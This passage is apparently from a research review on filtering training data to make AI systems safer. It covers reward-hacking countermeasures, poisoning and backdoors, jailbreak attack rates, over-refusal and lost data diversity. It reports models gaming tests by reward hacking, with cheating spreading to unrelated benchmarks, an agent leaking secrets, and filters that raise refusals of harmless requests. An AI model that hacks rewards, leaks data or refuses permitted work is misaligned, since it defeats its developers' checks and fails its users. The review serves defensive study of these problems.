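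The demonstrations in this test came from another AI model, o4-mini, and 10% of them were hacks. Suppose 90% of the passing answers from the model being trained are hacks, and the discriminator only distinguishes hacks from honest answers. A hack then earns 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9) = 0.1 and an honest answer earns 0.9, so training strongly discourages hacking. But the two rewards become equal once the model hacks as often as the demonstrators, and below that rate hacks earn more. An ideal discriminator would therefore bring hacking down to 10%, not 1%. Perhaps the real discriminator learned a cruder rule, or the model's hacks became too rare for it to learn from them.

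When Damani and colleagues removed the automatic check and rewarded only resemblance, accuracy didn't meaningfully improve in the number task or in a separate bug-fixing test. With both parts of the reward, bug-fixing accuracy rose from 50% to 65%, and the model made small edits like those of human programmers. With only the automatic check, the model tended to rewrite the whole program.

The choice of representation mattered here too. In a story-writing test, a discriminator given full stories relied heavily on their length, which made training unstable. It worked better when given short summaries of each story's plot, style and tone.

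The design works more like a penalty than a filter, because a suspicious answer stays in the group with a reward near zero. A hard filter could use the same discriminator to apply the ratio rule, keeping only answers that the model produces at most $c$ times as often as the demonstrators do. In the ideal case, this filter would stop encouraging a hack once it became $c$ times as common as in the demonstrations, but would not make it rarer. With $c = 2$ and demonstrators who hack 10% of the time, hacking could settle near 20%. A hard filter would therefore need much cleaner trusted examples than this experiment used.

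### Matching the demonstrations' reward

An older method compares only the scores of the demonstrations and the model's answers. Rita, Strub and colleagues (2024), in *Countering Reward Over-optimization in LLM with Demonstration-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, replace the goal of maximising a reward $r$ with

$$R(y) = -\bigl(r(y) - r(y_d)\bigr)^2$$

where $y_d$ is a human demonstration for the same prompt. The model does best when its answer scores exactly as well as the human's. An answer that scores much higher is as bad as one that scores much lower, so the model has no reason to push the score to extremes.

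In one test, Llama 2 7B was trained to write positive film reviews. When it was trained to maximise a sentiment classifier's score, another AI model rated its reviews as almost completely unnatural. Training it to match the classifier's score for human reviews kept its reviews natural, and it succeeded at the task more often than when it was trained by imitation.

The method controls only the scores that someone chose to include, and this weakness appeared when the model summarised online posts. The model's summaries scored 4.17 on average, close to the human average of 4.14, but they averaged 138 tokens while the human ones averaged 40. The model's average length fell to 39 tokens only after the researchers added length as a second score to match.

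A hard filter could apply the same idea by dropping rollouts that score far above the trusted examples. This would take little compute and would be useful when hacks earn implausibly high rewards, as in the biography task. It would not catch hacks in the coding environment, where a hack and an honest solution both earn 3.5 points.

### Restricting updates to trusted directions

The last approach filters the changes to the model instead of its rollouts. In *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026) observed that the main direction in which the parameters moved stayed fairly constant in a clean training run, but changed much more in a run where the model learned to hack.

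They therefore began with a short period of training on clean examples, and used a standard matrix method, singular value decomposition, to find the few directions that accounted for most of the change. During reinforcement learning, they replaced each gradient $G$ with

$$G' = U \Lambda U^{\top} G$$

The columns of $U$ are the trusted directions, and the diagonal matrix $\Lambda$ gives more weight to those that mattered most in clean training. For example, if a gradient is (3, 4) and the only trusted direction is (1, 0), the update uses (3, 0) and discards the rest.

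They tested this by training Qwen2.5-3B on mathematics problems with a loophole in the prompt. The true reward below measures performance without the loophole. An epoch is one pass through the training problems. SAM is an existing method that makes training less sensitive to small parameter changes.

| Training method | Highest true reward | After one epoch | After two epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.505 | 0.190 | 0.00 |
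| SAM | 0.525 | 0.44 | 0.00 |
| One trusted direction | 0.522 | 0.516 | 0.514 |
| Five trusted directions | 0.530 | 0.518 | 0.529 |
| Ten trusted directions | 0.541 | 0.532 | 0.510 |

The highest rewards with and without filtering are nearly the same, so the main benefit of filtering is that performance doesn't collapse later. Stopping ordinary training at its peak would have worked almost as well, but developers rarely have the true reward, which they would need to know when to stop. With ordinary training, the reward that includes the loophole rose to about 0.9 within 50 steps. With one trusted direction, it had not reached that level after 400 steps, while with five or ten directions the model avoided hacking for about 200 steps. Using fewer directions is therefore safer but limits how much the model can learn.

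Deng and colleagues describe the work as preliminary. They didn't compare the trusted directions with the same number of random ones, so some of the delay may come simply from restricting the updates.

The experiment suggests that the effect that training on a rollout would have on the model can be a useful measure of similarity, as it was for fine-tuning text. A hard filter could drop rollouts whose gradients point mostly outside the trusted directions, but it would also discard the parts of those rollouts that resemble clean training, which projection keeps. Because it would assess each rollout separately, it could also miss a drift made up of many small steps that each look acceptable.

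## Setting the cut-off and testing the result

A score ranks episodes, but developers still have to choose a cut-off and test whether filtering made the trained system safer. The same ranking can leave many bad episodes in the data or remove much of the good data, depending on the cut-off.

### Weighing the two errors

A filter can reject a good episode or keep a bad one. Suppose that losing a good episode costs $C_{\text{lose}}$, keeping a bad one costs $C_{\text{keep}}$, and a given episode has probability $p$ of being bad. Rejecting it costs $(1-p)\,C_{\text{lose}}$ on average, and keeping it costs $p\,C_{\text{keep}}$. Rejecting is cheaper when

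$$p > \frac{C_{\text{lose}}}{C_{\text{lose}} + C_{\text{keep}}}$$

*The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) derives a more general version of this rule. If keeping a bad episode does 99 times as much harm as losing a good one, developers should reject any episode with more than a 1% chance of being bad, even though nearly all the episodes just above that cut-off are good.

Similarity scores aren't probabilities, so developers need a labelled sample to estimate what share of episodes at each score is bad. That estimate depends on the mix of good and bad episodes in the sample. Suppose a classifier trained on equal numbers of each gives an episode a 90% chance of being bad, or odds of 9 to 1. If only 2% of the real pool is bad, Elkan's correction multiplies those odds by 2/98, and the chance falls to about 16%.

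### A worked example

In a hypothetical pool of 10,000 episodes, 200 are bad. A looser filter removes 90% of the bad episodes but also 10% of the good ones. A stricter filter removes 99% of the bad episodes but also 40% of the good ones.

| | Good episodes kept | Bad episodes kept | Total kept | Share bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 9,800 | 200 | 10,000 | 2.00% |
| Looser filter | 8,820 | 20 | 8,840 | 0.23% |
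| Stricter filter | 5,880 | 2 | 5,882 | 0.03% |

The stricter filter removes 18 more bad episodes and loses 2,940 more good ones, or about 163 good episodes for each bad one. Under the rule's assumption that harms simply add up, the stricter filter is worthwhile when keeping one bad episode does more harm than losing 163 good ones.

The harm from bad episodes may not grow in proportion to their number, though, because a model may need to see a certain number of them before it learns anything from them. *Countdown-Code* shows that a share of 1.2% can be enough. The researchers collected about 16,000 solutions to the number task from o4-mini and kept the 15,599 that passed the tests. Hacks pass the tests too, so about 190 of them remained in the kept data. Nobody had asked o4-mini to cheat, but it sometimes did when it couldn't find an answer.

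The researchers then fine-tuned six models that had not learned to hack through reinforcement learning alone. Hacking was still close to zero after fine-tuning, but once reinforcement learning began, it rose to 80–90% in Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B. Llama 3.1 8B stayed near zero, and some smaller models stayed below 20%. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) reports a similar sensitivity. Adding 1–5% misaligned examples to clean instruction data made models substantially more dishonest, and lower shares reduced the dishonesty but did not eliminate it.

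These results justify filtering the invented pool, which starts with 2% bad episodes. They don't show which filter to use, because both filters leave a share of bad episodes between zero and 1.2%, and *Countdown-Code* tested no shares in that range.

It is also unclear whether the share or the number of bad episodes matters more. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) studied backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a particular phrase triggers. About 250 planted documents could create a backdoor in models of very different sizes, but 100 were not enough. In fine-tuning, increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference.

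*Countdown-Code* suggests the opposite for small models. In a second experiment, with only 2,000 solutions, Llama 3.2 3B learned to hack about 80% of the time when 100 of them (5%) were hacks. The same model hacked less than 20% of the time after training on the larger dataset, which contained 190 hacks. The stricter filter in the invented example does better by either measure, since it leaves a tenth as many bad episodes and their share of the data is about a seventh as large.

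The few bad examples that a filter misses can be enough for an attack to succeed. In *TraceGuard*, Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026) tested a filter on image-text pairs, some of which attackers had altered. In one case the filter removed 91% of the altered examples, yet the attack still succeeded 94% of the time, about the same as without a filter. Removing only the altered examples that the filter had caught left the success rate at 79%, while removing every altered example cut it to under 2%.

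The stricter filter is therefore easiest to justify when someone may have planted bad episodes, or when later reinforcement learning could amplify a rare habit. It is harder to justify when the bad episodes are mostly just clumsy.

The value of the lost data also matters. Lei, Cheng and Tao (2026) found in *Offline Behavioral Data Selection* that policies for simulated walking robots reached 90% of their full performance when trained on a random 1–5% of the data. Those datasets held hundreds of thousands to millions of recorded moments, so even a small fraction was a lot of data. A random subset also keeps the variety of the original, which a strict filter may not.

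Developers also need evidence that a filter catches 99% of bad episodes. To rule out a miss rate above 1% at the usual 95% confidence level, they need about 300 known bad episodes, even if the filter catches them all. The invented pool has only 200 bad episodes, so developers would have to make more, and artificial ones may be easier to catch. Small errors can matter a great deal here. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), which concerns removing unwanted knowledge from training text, found that when a classifier makes few errors, even a small increase makes filtering much less effective.

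### Fixed fractions and fixed scores

If developers remove a fixed fraction of the pool, such as the lowest-scoring 5%, the number of episodes they remove doesn't depend on how many are bad. In a pool of 10,000 clean episodes, they lose 500 good ones. If 2,000 of the 10,000 are bad, the same rule leaves at least 1,500 bad episodes in the data.

TraceGuard adapts the fraction it removes to each pool to avoid this problem. When attackers had altered 20% of the data, removing a fixed 5% left one attack succeeding 97.6% of the time. The adaptive version removed about 20% of the data and cut the success rate to 4%. But it also removed 5–10% of the examples from clean collections and 20% from a mixture of clean sources. When no examples stand out, it still removes the smallest fraction it has tried.

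A fixed cut-off, such as a score of 0.3, can remove almost nothing from a clean pool, but the same score can mean different things in different pools. Xin (2026), in *What Should We Remove?*, audited filters that remove mathematics problems from training data if they are too similar to problems in standard tests. These filters use a reference set of unwanted examples, though their aim is fair testing rather than safety. At a similarity cut-off of 0.90, about 22% of the flagged matches were real copies in one group of problem collections, compared with 67% in another.

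Xin also decided, before seeing any labels, to choose from five cut-offs by taking the loosest one at which at least 90% of the flagged matches were real, counting uncertain cases as wrong. None of the five qualified, and Xin reported the failure instead of lowering the target. Developers who set a target after seeing the results can nearly always find a cut-off that meets it.

One practical compromise is to score vetted good episodes that are not in the trusted set, and place the cut-off where the filter would reject 1% of them. A clean pool of the same kind would then lose about 1%, and a worse pool would lose more. Developers would have to repeat this whenever the source of the episodes or the scoring model changed. Removing a fixed fraction of the pool is still useful for comparing filters, because every filter removes the same amount.

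The exact fraction of data kept may not matter much if it is roughly right. *Understanding the Gain from Data Filtering in Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (2025) simulated a dataset in which 30% of the examples were clean. Compared with training on everything, keeping anywhere from 20% to 50% of the data lowered the error by 40–47%, while keeping only 1% raised it by 74%. That experiment measured accuracy, and safety may be more sensitive to the fraction kept.

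### How much SafeTulu should remove

Reddy and colleagues also trained Llama 3.2 1B after removing different fractions of Tulu 3 with either their gradient filter or the AI judge. The table shows the average success of the GCG attack over three training runs.

| Share removed | AI judge | Gradient filter |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 38.0% | 38.0% |
| 5% | 36.3% | 35.0% |
| 10% | 35.0% | 33.7% |
| 20% | 39.0% | 30.3% |
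| 40% | 43.0% | 39.0% |

Both filters helped only up to a point. Reddy and colleagues suggest that the judge runs out of damaging examples after removing about 10% of the data, and the gradient filter after about 20%, and that both then start removing data that supports safety. This is plausible, particularly for the gradient filter, which already removed many safety-training examples at 20% and would remove at least as many at 40%.

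However, the comparison didn't include removing a random 40% of the data, so some of the rise may come from having less data. It also covers only one small model and one attack, so 20% isn't a general recommendation.

### What to do with rejected episodes

Dropping rejected episodes is the simplest option, and few alternatives do better when developers can identify bad episodes reliably. In *Countdown-Code*, removing every hack before fine-tuning gave the highest true success rate of all the remedies tested. This required an exact check of each solution, but only once, whereas penalties need a detector that runs throughout reinforcement learning.

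Keeping rejected episodes at a lower weight preserves some of their variety, but the bad data this adds can outweigh the benefit. The looser filter in the invented example rejects 180 bad episodes and 980 good ones. Keeping them all at a tenth of their normal weight adds the equivalent of 98 good episodes and 18 bad ones, which nearly doubles the amount of bad data. Lower weights make more sense for rejected episodes near the cut-off than for those far from it.

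Human review is also most useful near the cut-off. If the looser and stricter filters use the same score with different cut-offs, 2,958 episodes fall between the two cut-offs, and only 18 of them are bad. If reviewers check all of these, catch nine in ten of the bad ones and accept all the good ones, the final dataset has about 8,824 episodes, of which about four are bad. This dataset is as large as the looser filter's and almost as clean as the stricter filter's. At five minutes per episode, the review would take about 250 hours.

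An AI judge may be able to do some of this work. In Xin's audit, a rule that used an AI judge to check many of the uncertain matches found 98% of the known copies in new collections, and 98% of what it flagged was correct. No similarity cut-off came close to achieving both figures.

Correcting an episode means keeping the situation and replacing the behaviour. Lei and colleagues used datasets in which weaker policies had produced the situations and a near-expert policy supplied the actions. This can preserve awkward situations that experts rarely get into. But the corrections are only as good as their source, and a corrected episode may still carry something harmful, since removing harmful steps didn't fix Dixit's leaking agent.

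Developers can also keep bad episodes as labelled negatives to train a detector, measure its catch rate or teach a policy what to avoid, as SafeDICE does. Training a language model to imitate them under a warning label is riskier. *Countdown-Code* tried a version of this called inoculation prompting, in which the training prompt includes an instruction to exploit the loophole. When the instruction was left out after training, hacking almost disappeared.

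But the label itself can become a trigger for misaligned behaviour. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (*Homeopathic Learning*, 2026) trained Qwen3-8B on reward hacks, each with a prompt that gave passing the grading script as the only goal. With this hacking prompt, the trained model gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions 6.7% of the time. When 20% of the training set was hacks and the rest was clean answers under an ordinary prompt, the rate with the hacking prompt rose to 15.7%. Under the ordinary prompt, it stayed near 4%.

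Clarke and colleagues suggest that the clean examples provide a contrast. If every example has both the task and the special prompt, the training data doesn't show which of them goes with the bad behaviour. Clean examples of the same task link the behaviour to the prompt. Developers who keep labelled negatives should therefore test the model with and without the label. They should also test the full mixture, because the bad examples may look harmless on their own.

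Another option is to train removable parameters on the flagged data, as GRAFT does. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) found that a method of this kind removed unwanted knowledge better than filtering did, unless the filter caught every bad example. The method also made training somewhat less efficient.

### Testing the filter

Developers can check the data before any training, then train models to compare four methods: the filter, training on everything, random removal and a content-based judge. With three seeds per method, this takes 12 training runs. A seed is a number that fixes the random choices in training, such as the order of the examples. Each check below guards against a particular false conclusion.

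1. Read samples from both sides of the cut-off, without seeing their scores. It is easy to assume that whatever the filter rejected was bad. In Xin's audit, reviewers found that 52 of 59 sampled problems rejected at the loosest cut-off were not copies at all. The examples that SafeTulu removed include a user saying "hi" and the model offering to help.

2. Check whether the score merely tracks length, format or language. Otherwise developers may think they have a detector of harmful influence when they have a word counter. They should compare kept and rejected examples within one source at a time, and try a filter that uses length alone. Reddy and colleagues found that rejected examples were 40% shorter than kept ones in one subset and 11% longer in another, so length alone doesn't explain their filter. But in a collection of real conversations, it removed English ones about 1.5 times as often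 as those in other languages.

3. Compare with training on everything. Without this comparison, a filter can get credit for preventing a problem that would never have occurred. Llama 3.1 8B hardly hacked in *Countdown-Code* even after training on the contaminated data, so any filter tested only on that model would have looked successful.

4. Compare with random removal of the same size. This keeps developers from crediting the score with an effect of having less data. In one of Li and colleagues' TraceGuard tests, random removal left the attack succeeding more than 87% of the time, while removing the same number of examples with TraceGuard cut this to 4.2%. There, the choice of examples clearly mattered.

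5. Compare with a content-based judge. A complicated score may beat random removal and still be unnecessary. In the SafeTulu comparison, the judge and the gradient filter were only 1.3 percentage points apart when each removed 10%, which is within the variation between training runs. The advantage of gradients became clear only at 20%.

6. Use several seeds, so that a lucky run doesn't pass for an improvement. SafeTulu's gain against ActorBreaker on Qwen 3 1.7B was 6.7 percentage points, but the average for the unfiltered model had a standard error of 4.4 points. The gain is only about 1.5 times its own standard error, so this result is weak on its own. The GCG result for the same model is much stronger.

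7. Measure safety on attacks unrelated to the reference set. A filter may remove only the topics in its reference set, and a similar test would make that look like general safety. The choice of test matters even for filters that block users' requests. *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (2026) found that loosening the cut-off of one such filter barely changed the results on one set of harmful requests but let through many more from another. Developers should also test other tasks. After training on the number task, Qwen2.5-7B cheated in 38% of the solutions that passed the visible tests on a separate programming benchmark, up from 3%.

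8. Measure over-refusal and ability. A model that refuses everything, or can no longer do its job, will look safe in an attack test. In *Countdown-Code*, a strict warning against tampering suppressed hacking but also reduced the model's true success rate to zero. When Reddy and colleagues filtered data for Olmo 2 1B with the AI judge, attack success under GCG fell by only 2 percentage points, while refusals of harmless requests rose from 49.5% to 57.3%.

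## What a strict filter throws away

A similarity filter rejects behaviour that is unlike the trusted examples, including some good behaviour. For example, a robot that drops a spoon, backs off and picks it up again passes through positions that no tidy demonstration contains. A robot that is about to break something does too, so the two runs may get similar distance-based scores.

A filter can remove most examples of a rare behaviour while losing few good runs overall. Suppose that 98 of the 10,000 runs in the invented pool show a recovery from a mistake. The looser filter keeps 8,840 runs and loses only 10% of the good ones, but that loss could include 80% of the recoveries and only 9% of the other good runs. About 20 recoveries would then remain, and their share of the data would fall from about 1% to 0.2%.

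The recoveries that remain are also less varied. If the 98 runs show 14 kinds of recovery, with seven runs of each, and every run has an independent 20% chance of surviving, a given kind disappears with probability $0.8^7$, or about 21%. The filter would remove about three of the 14 kinds. Runs of the same kind tend to get similar scores, so the real loss would probably be larger.

Recoveries, in which the robot returns to a familiar earlier position, are scarce even before filtering. *RaC* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) examined a 1% sample of DROID, a widely used collection of robot demonstrations, and found recoveries in only 3.68% of the episodes. Corrections, which push the task forward from a bad position, appeared in 16.58%.

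### Why lost recoveries can make a policy less safe

A cloned policy can drift into unfamiliar states through its own small errors. Belkhale, Cui and Sadigh, in *Data Quality in Imitation Learning* (2023), put a limit on how far this can carry a policy from its demonstrator:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\rho_A \,\|\, \rho_E) \le \frac{1}{H}\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}(H-t)\;\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\rho_A^t}\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi_A(\cdot\mid s)\,\|\,\pi_E(\cdot\mid s))\big]$$

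Here $\rho_A$ and $\rho_E$ describe which states the trained policy $\pi_A$ and the demonstrator $\pi_E$ visit in a run of $H$ steps, and $\rho_A^t$ covers step $t$ alone. Each disagreement between the policies is weighted by the number of steps left, including the current one, so in a 100-step run a mismatch at the first step counts 100 times as much as one at the last. The average is over states that the trained policy visits, but cloning reduces disagreement only in states that the demonstrations contain, and nothing limits it elsewhere.

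As a rough illustration, suppose a policy has a 1% chance of making a mistake at each of 100 steps, and any mistake it doesn't recover from makes the run fail. A policy that recovers from 90% of its mistakes would fail in about 10% of runs, while one that recovers from 20% would fail in about 55%.

A policy that hasn't learned to recover from mistakes can behave badly even when it succeeds. In a simulated assembly task, Hu and colleagues trained one policy only on complete expert demonstrations. In one unusually long run, its arms kept pressing with excessive force until the part went in. A policy that had learned to back off and try again would have had a gentler option, though each retry adds contact and time near people.

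### Quantity against quality

A filter has to remove enough bad data to be worth using and leave enough good data to learn from. Liu, Zhao and colleagues called this the quantity-quality dilemma in *Curriculum Offline Imitating Learning* (2021). They took about 2,000 runs saved while a simulated walking robot learned from scratch, and trained four policies to imitate the best 10%, 25%, 50% or 100% by reward. All four policies were mediocre. The small sets contained good walking but left the policy prone to compounding errors, while the large sets included a lot of poor walking.

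At each stage of their remedy, the learner picks runs that it could nearly have produced itself, meaning that at least 95% of the actions are probable enough under its current policy. It clones these runs, removes them from the pool and raises the minimum reward for the next stage. This is also a similarity filter, but the reference is the learner's own policy, which changes as the learner improves.

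| Simulated robot | Average reward in the data | Cloning everything | Staged selection | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 975 | 1,480 | 2,873 | 3,163 |
| Walker | 2,685 | 2,100 | 4,391 | 4,866 |
| Half-cheetah | 7,122 | 6,126 | 9,329 | 9,739 |

The method needs a reward for every run, which a safety team may not have. Still, runs that would be poor examples of the final behaviour turned out to be useful in training towards it.

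Some filtering is necessary because bad demonstrations make policies worse. Belkhale and colleagues trained policies to fit a square nut onto a peg, each by cloning 100 demonstrations from people of similar skill. The policies succeeded 36% of the time with the better demonstrators, 12% with the middling ones and 2% with the worst. *Imitating What Works* (2026) reports that a robot policy's predictions get much worse when its training data includes runs with large tracking errors.

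Belkhale and colleagues also separated two sources of variety. In some datasets, random disturbances pushed the robot around while a scripted demonstrator responded consistently. In others, the demonstrator's own actions varied randomly. Both spread the robot over a similar range of states. The disturbances usually helped the learner, up to a point, but erratic actions were worse for it, and much worse when there were few demonstrations. An ideal filter would therefore keep unusual situations and remove erratic responses to them, but a single score for the whole episode can't distinguish the two.

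Lei and colleagues found that small random samples can be nearly enough, but they needed larger samples when experts had collected the data. They propose a selection rule that prefers good actions in rare states, which is close to the opposite of a similarity filter. Their rule clearly beat random selection.

### How much variety helps a robot

Shi, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Is Diversity All You Need for Scalable Robotic Manipulation?*, came close to directly testing data selection by resemblance. They took three samples, each 10% of a collection of over a million robot runs, and pretrained a model on each. They then fine-tuned all three models on the same four target tasks.

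| 10% sample | Average score on the target tasks |
|---|---|
| a limited set of scenes | 0.33 |
| the tasks most relevant to the targets | 0.36 |
| a random 10% of every task | 0.46 |

The broad sample did better even though fewer of its episodes contained the skills that the target tasks needed (59% against 71%). Four tasks are weak evidence for a general rule, but the survey *Data Pyramid for Embodied Manipulation* (2026) also concludes that diversity often matters more than the number of runs.

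Some variety only makes learning harder. Shi and colleagues found that removing differences in speed between human operators improved performance by 15%, as much as using 2.5 times the pretraining data. They kept the differences in route, which they regard as meaningful strategies.

Luo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Entropy*, tested routes directly. They shifted, rotated and scaled each path so that only its shape mattered, then measured the variety of shapes as

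$$H_G = \ln d_{\text{eff}} + \ln \sum_j \lambda_j, \qquad d_{\text{eff}} = \exp\Big(-\sum_j p_j \ln p_j\Big)$$

where $\lambda_j$ is the variance along the $j$-th independent way in which the paths differ, and $p_j$ is its share of the total. The effective number of ways, $d_{\text{eff}}$, is 1 if all the variance lies along one of them and 4 if it divides equally among four.

When a real robot stacked cubes, success rose with variety until about $H_G = 3.3$, then fell. On two easier tasks, opening a drawer and placing a toy in a basket, success only fell as variety increased. In simulation, the best level of variety dropped as the number of demonstrations grew, and a large pretrained model did worse with almost any added variety. Luo and colleagues conclude that the better a learner already is at a task, the less variety it needs.

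When a developer fine-tunes a capable model on an easy task, removing episodes with unusual routes may therefore do no harm, and may even help. Luo and colleagues varied only how the arm approached its target in successful runs, so their results don't justify removing episodes that include recoveries from mistakes.

*DiscoDemo*, which deliberately generated many different successful solutions, also found that moderate variety worked best. Policies trained on its demonstrations succeeded 62% of the time in simulation and 78% on a real robot, compared with 40% and 39% for the best alternative. Without the reward for variety, its generator found quick, direct solutions, but policies trained on those had trouble recovering once they strayed.

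### Narrower style and missing dialects

In text, a filter that favours typical answers makes the dataset more uniform. Suppose a feature of the answers, such as formality, follows a bell curve, and the filter keeps the most typical 80%. The standard deviation falls by about a third. Suppose also that a model trained on the kept answers writes the next dataset, where formality again follows a bell curve with the reduced standard deviation. After three rounds of filtering, the standard deviation is below 30% of the original.

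Repeated fine-tuning makes text repetitive even without such a filter. *No Model Required* (2026) counters this by selecting documents with little long-range repetition. Compared with no filtering, this gave 42% more unique three-word sequences and a 30% larger vocabulary. Selecting documents by the model's own token probabilities gave no significant benefit. After one round, the documents scored nearly alike on this measure (the standard deviation fell from 2.17 to 0.13), so the filter was choosing almost at random. Other likelihood filters could have the same problem with model-written text.

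Dialects can disappear in a similar way, even when nobody objects to them. Suppose a developer wants only English text and drops every document that a language detector is unsure about. *The Generative AI Ethics Playbook* (2025) points out that this removes non-standard and minority English, and that the resulting model handles those dialects badly.

In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) counted documents in African American Language in language model pretraining collections. C4, a large collection of web pages, is available with or without filtering by a block list of offensive words. The list removes about 8% of all documents but, by these counts, 37% of those that a classifier identifies as African American Language, which reduces their share of the collection from 0.11% to 0.07%. Their share is 0.0009% in FineWeb-Edu, which is strictly filtered for educational text.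 Most of the 16 filters that Deas and colleagues tested were more likely to keep White Mainstream English than African American Language.

The absolute numbers are unreliable, because annotators who speak African American Language found its features in fewer than half of the documents they checked. Many of the others were lists of search terms or artists' names. More than a quarter of the African American Language texts in C4 may also be unsuitable for a model to imitate, so some of what the block list removes may not be worth keeping.

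Filters are also more likely to flag mentions of some groups than others. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) studied web sentences that at least one of four filters had flagged. A list of sexual vocabulary flagged 76.8% of the sentences mentioning transgender people and 48.5% of those mentioning cisgender people, while a list of slurs flagged a slightly higher share of the sentences mentioning cisgender people. In a sample of 500 sentences, two annotators would have kept 88.5% of the content that filters had flagged, though the researchers deliberately included many cases on which the systems disagreed.

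Most of these filters target unwanted content, so they are related to a trusted-set filter but not equivalent to it. But a trusted-set filter can have the same effect without a list of banned words, because any dialect or viewpoint missing from the trusted set looks unfamiliar.

Ordinary tests are poor at revealing such losses. *FinerWeb-10BT* (2025) found that small language models trained on filtered web text scored higher on a common-sense benchmark with up to 25% less data. *No Safe Dose* (2026) found no systematic loss of quality from safety filtering in image generators. Both results are encouraging about average performance, but common language benchmarks draw on sources such as exam questions and video captions, so a model can improve on them while getting worse for people who speak a minority dialect.

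### Models that have never seen harmful text

Filtering may also weaken a model's ability to recognise harm. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained versions of Olmo-1B, a small language model, on a fixed amount of clean web text plus varying amounts of text from 4chan, an anonymous forum with a lot of abusive content. The more 4chan text a model was trained on, the better it detected toxic language. The researchers then tried to make the models less toxic. The toxicity scores below run from 0 to 100.

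| Treatment after pretraining | Clean text only | 10% from 4chan |
|---|---|---|
| none | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| supervised fine-tuning | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| training on pairs of better and worse answers | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

Steering pushes a model's activations away from a direction associated with toxicity while the model writes. Li and colleagues suggest that a model which has seen little toxic text has no clearly separate direction for it. If the toxicity direction has a cosine similarity of 0.8 with a harmless feature's direction, pushing the activations one unit against toxicity also reduces the harmless feature by 0.8. Training on more toxic text seems to make the two directions less similar.

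The benefit shrinks again above roughly 10–15%, and without any treatment the 4chan text makes the model more toxic. Supervised fine-tuning gained less than two points from it. Anyone who keeps bad data for this reason is relying on a later step to make good use of it.

The case for filtering is strongest for dangerous knowledge. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) found that removing text related to biological threats made models more resistant to later tampering. It contrasts this result with those for toxicity and compliance with harmful requests, where filtered models were sometimes less robust after safety training than unfiltered ones. One likely reason is that a model needs specific knowledge to describe a dangerous procedure but can form an insult from ordinary words.

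A model may also be able to learn to refuse questions about a subject without having read about it. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, models trained without medical tokens could still learn to refuse health questions, and they refused them substantially more often than unfiltered models did. Removing whole documents worked slightly less well than not filtering.

A filter on fine-tuning data is applied after pretraining, when the model has usually already been trained on plenty of harmful text. The more immediate danger at that stage is that the filter will remove examples of refusal, as happened with SafeTulu.

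### Excessive caution and narrowness

A strict filter can make a system too cautious or too narrow, and the two faults need different tests. An overcautious robot stops whenever a cup is out of place, and an overcautious chatbot refuses to explain how to kill a computer process. Overcaution can result when the trusted set contains too many stops or refusals. A narrow system attempts the task but always in the same way. For example, a robot grasps every cup by the handle from the left, or a chatbot answers every question in the same five-paragraph style.

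Over-refusal tests catch excessive caution but miss narrowness, because a narrow system refuses nothing. It may even be not cautious enough, like the robot arms that kept pressing. Developers can find narrowness by starting a robot from disturbed positions and counting how often it recovers, or by putting the same request to a chatbot in several dialects and comparing the answers. Narrowness may be acceptable in a machine that does one job in a fixed setting, as long as something else stops it when the setting changes.

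### Keeping rare good behaviour

The most direct remedy is to filter within situation types. The probability of a state and action under the trusted source splits into two parts:

$$D(s,a) = D(s)\,D(a \mid s)$$

A filter on $D(s,a)$ penalises an episode for being in an unusual situation, whereas a filter on $D(a \mid s)$ tests only whether the action was typical for that situation. Developers can approximate the second filter by grouping episodes. If they compare recoveries only with other recoveries and reject the worst 10%, 88 of the 98 remain, instead of 20.

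But a rare group can also contain bad episodes. If 40 of the pool's 200 bad runs also look like recoveries, the group has 138 runs and 29% of them are bad. Rejecting a tenth of the group would leave at least 26 bad runs. A group this small is better reviewed by hand, which takes less than 12 hours at five minutes a run. Shi and colleagues' result supports sampling from every task, but they didn't test similarity filtering within groups.

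Quotas are simpler, since developers only have to reserve a minimum share for each rare type. They should fill the quota with different runs where they can, because repeating the 20 surviving recoveries five times would restore their share to about 1% but still give the policy only 20 different recoveries to learn from. For text, *Diverse, not Short* (2025) selects for variety by keeping a pair of answers for training only if the preferred one is more diverse than the other.

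When the pool has too few good examples, developers have to collect more. Hu and colleagues let a trained robot work until failure looked imminent. An operator then took over, moved the robot back to a familiar position, completed that part of the task and ended the episode. The robot learned from the operator's actions but not from the mistake before them. With five hours of data, it hung up a shirt in 78.3% of 60 trials. An earlier system from another group had reached 75.0% with about 89 hours of expert demonstrations. The robots and set-ups differed, so the amounts of data are only roughly comparable, but on their own robot Hu and colleagues needed at most half as much data as they did with complete demonstrations.

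Collecting recovery data mainly takes operator time. *EgoRecovery* (2026) reduces that time by recording people as they use their own hands to recover from failures, which yields more than ten times as much usable recovery data per hour as steering a robot. *Recursive Self-Improvement of Visuomotor Policies through Local Recovery Supervision* (2026) uses failed runs to find where the policy needs help, but trains only on a teacher's actions that have passed a check.

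Staging failures in advance is less reliable, because people may not guess which mistakes a policy will make. Those mistakes also change with each round of training, so Hu and colleagues repeated the collection six to ten times for each real-world task.

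## Harmful tendencies that pass through the filter

A trained model may behave badly even if the filter removes every visible fault and keeps plenty of variety. Dixit's agent kept leaking secrets after training on episodes with the harmful steps removed. Later experiments removed bad behaviour from the training data more thoroughly, and some used data with no apparent connection to the trait the model acquired.

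### Honest answers, more cheating

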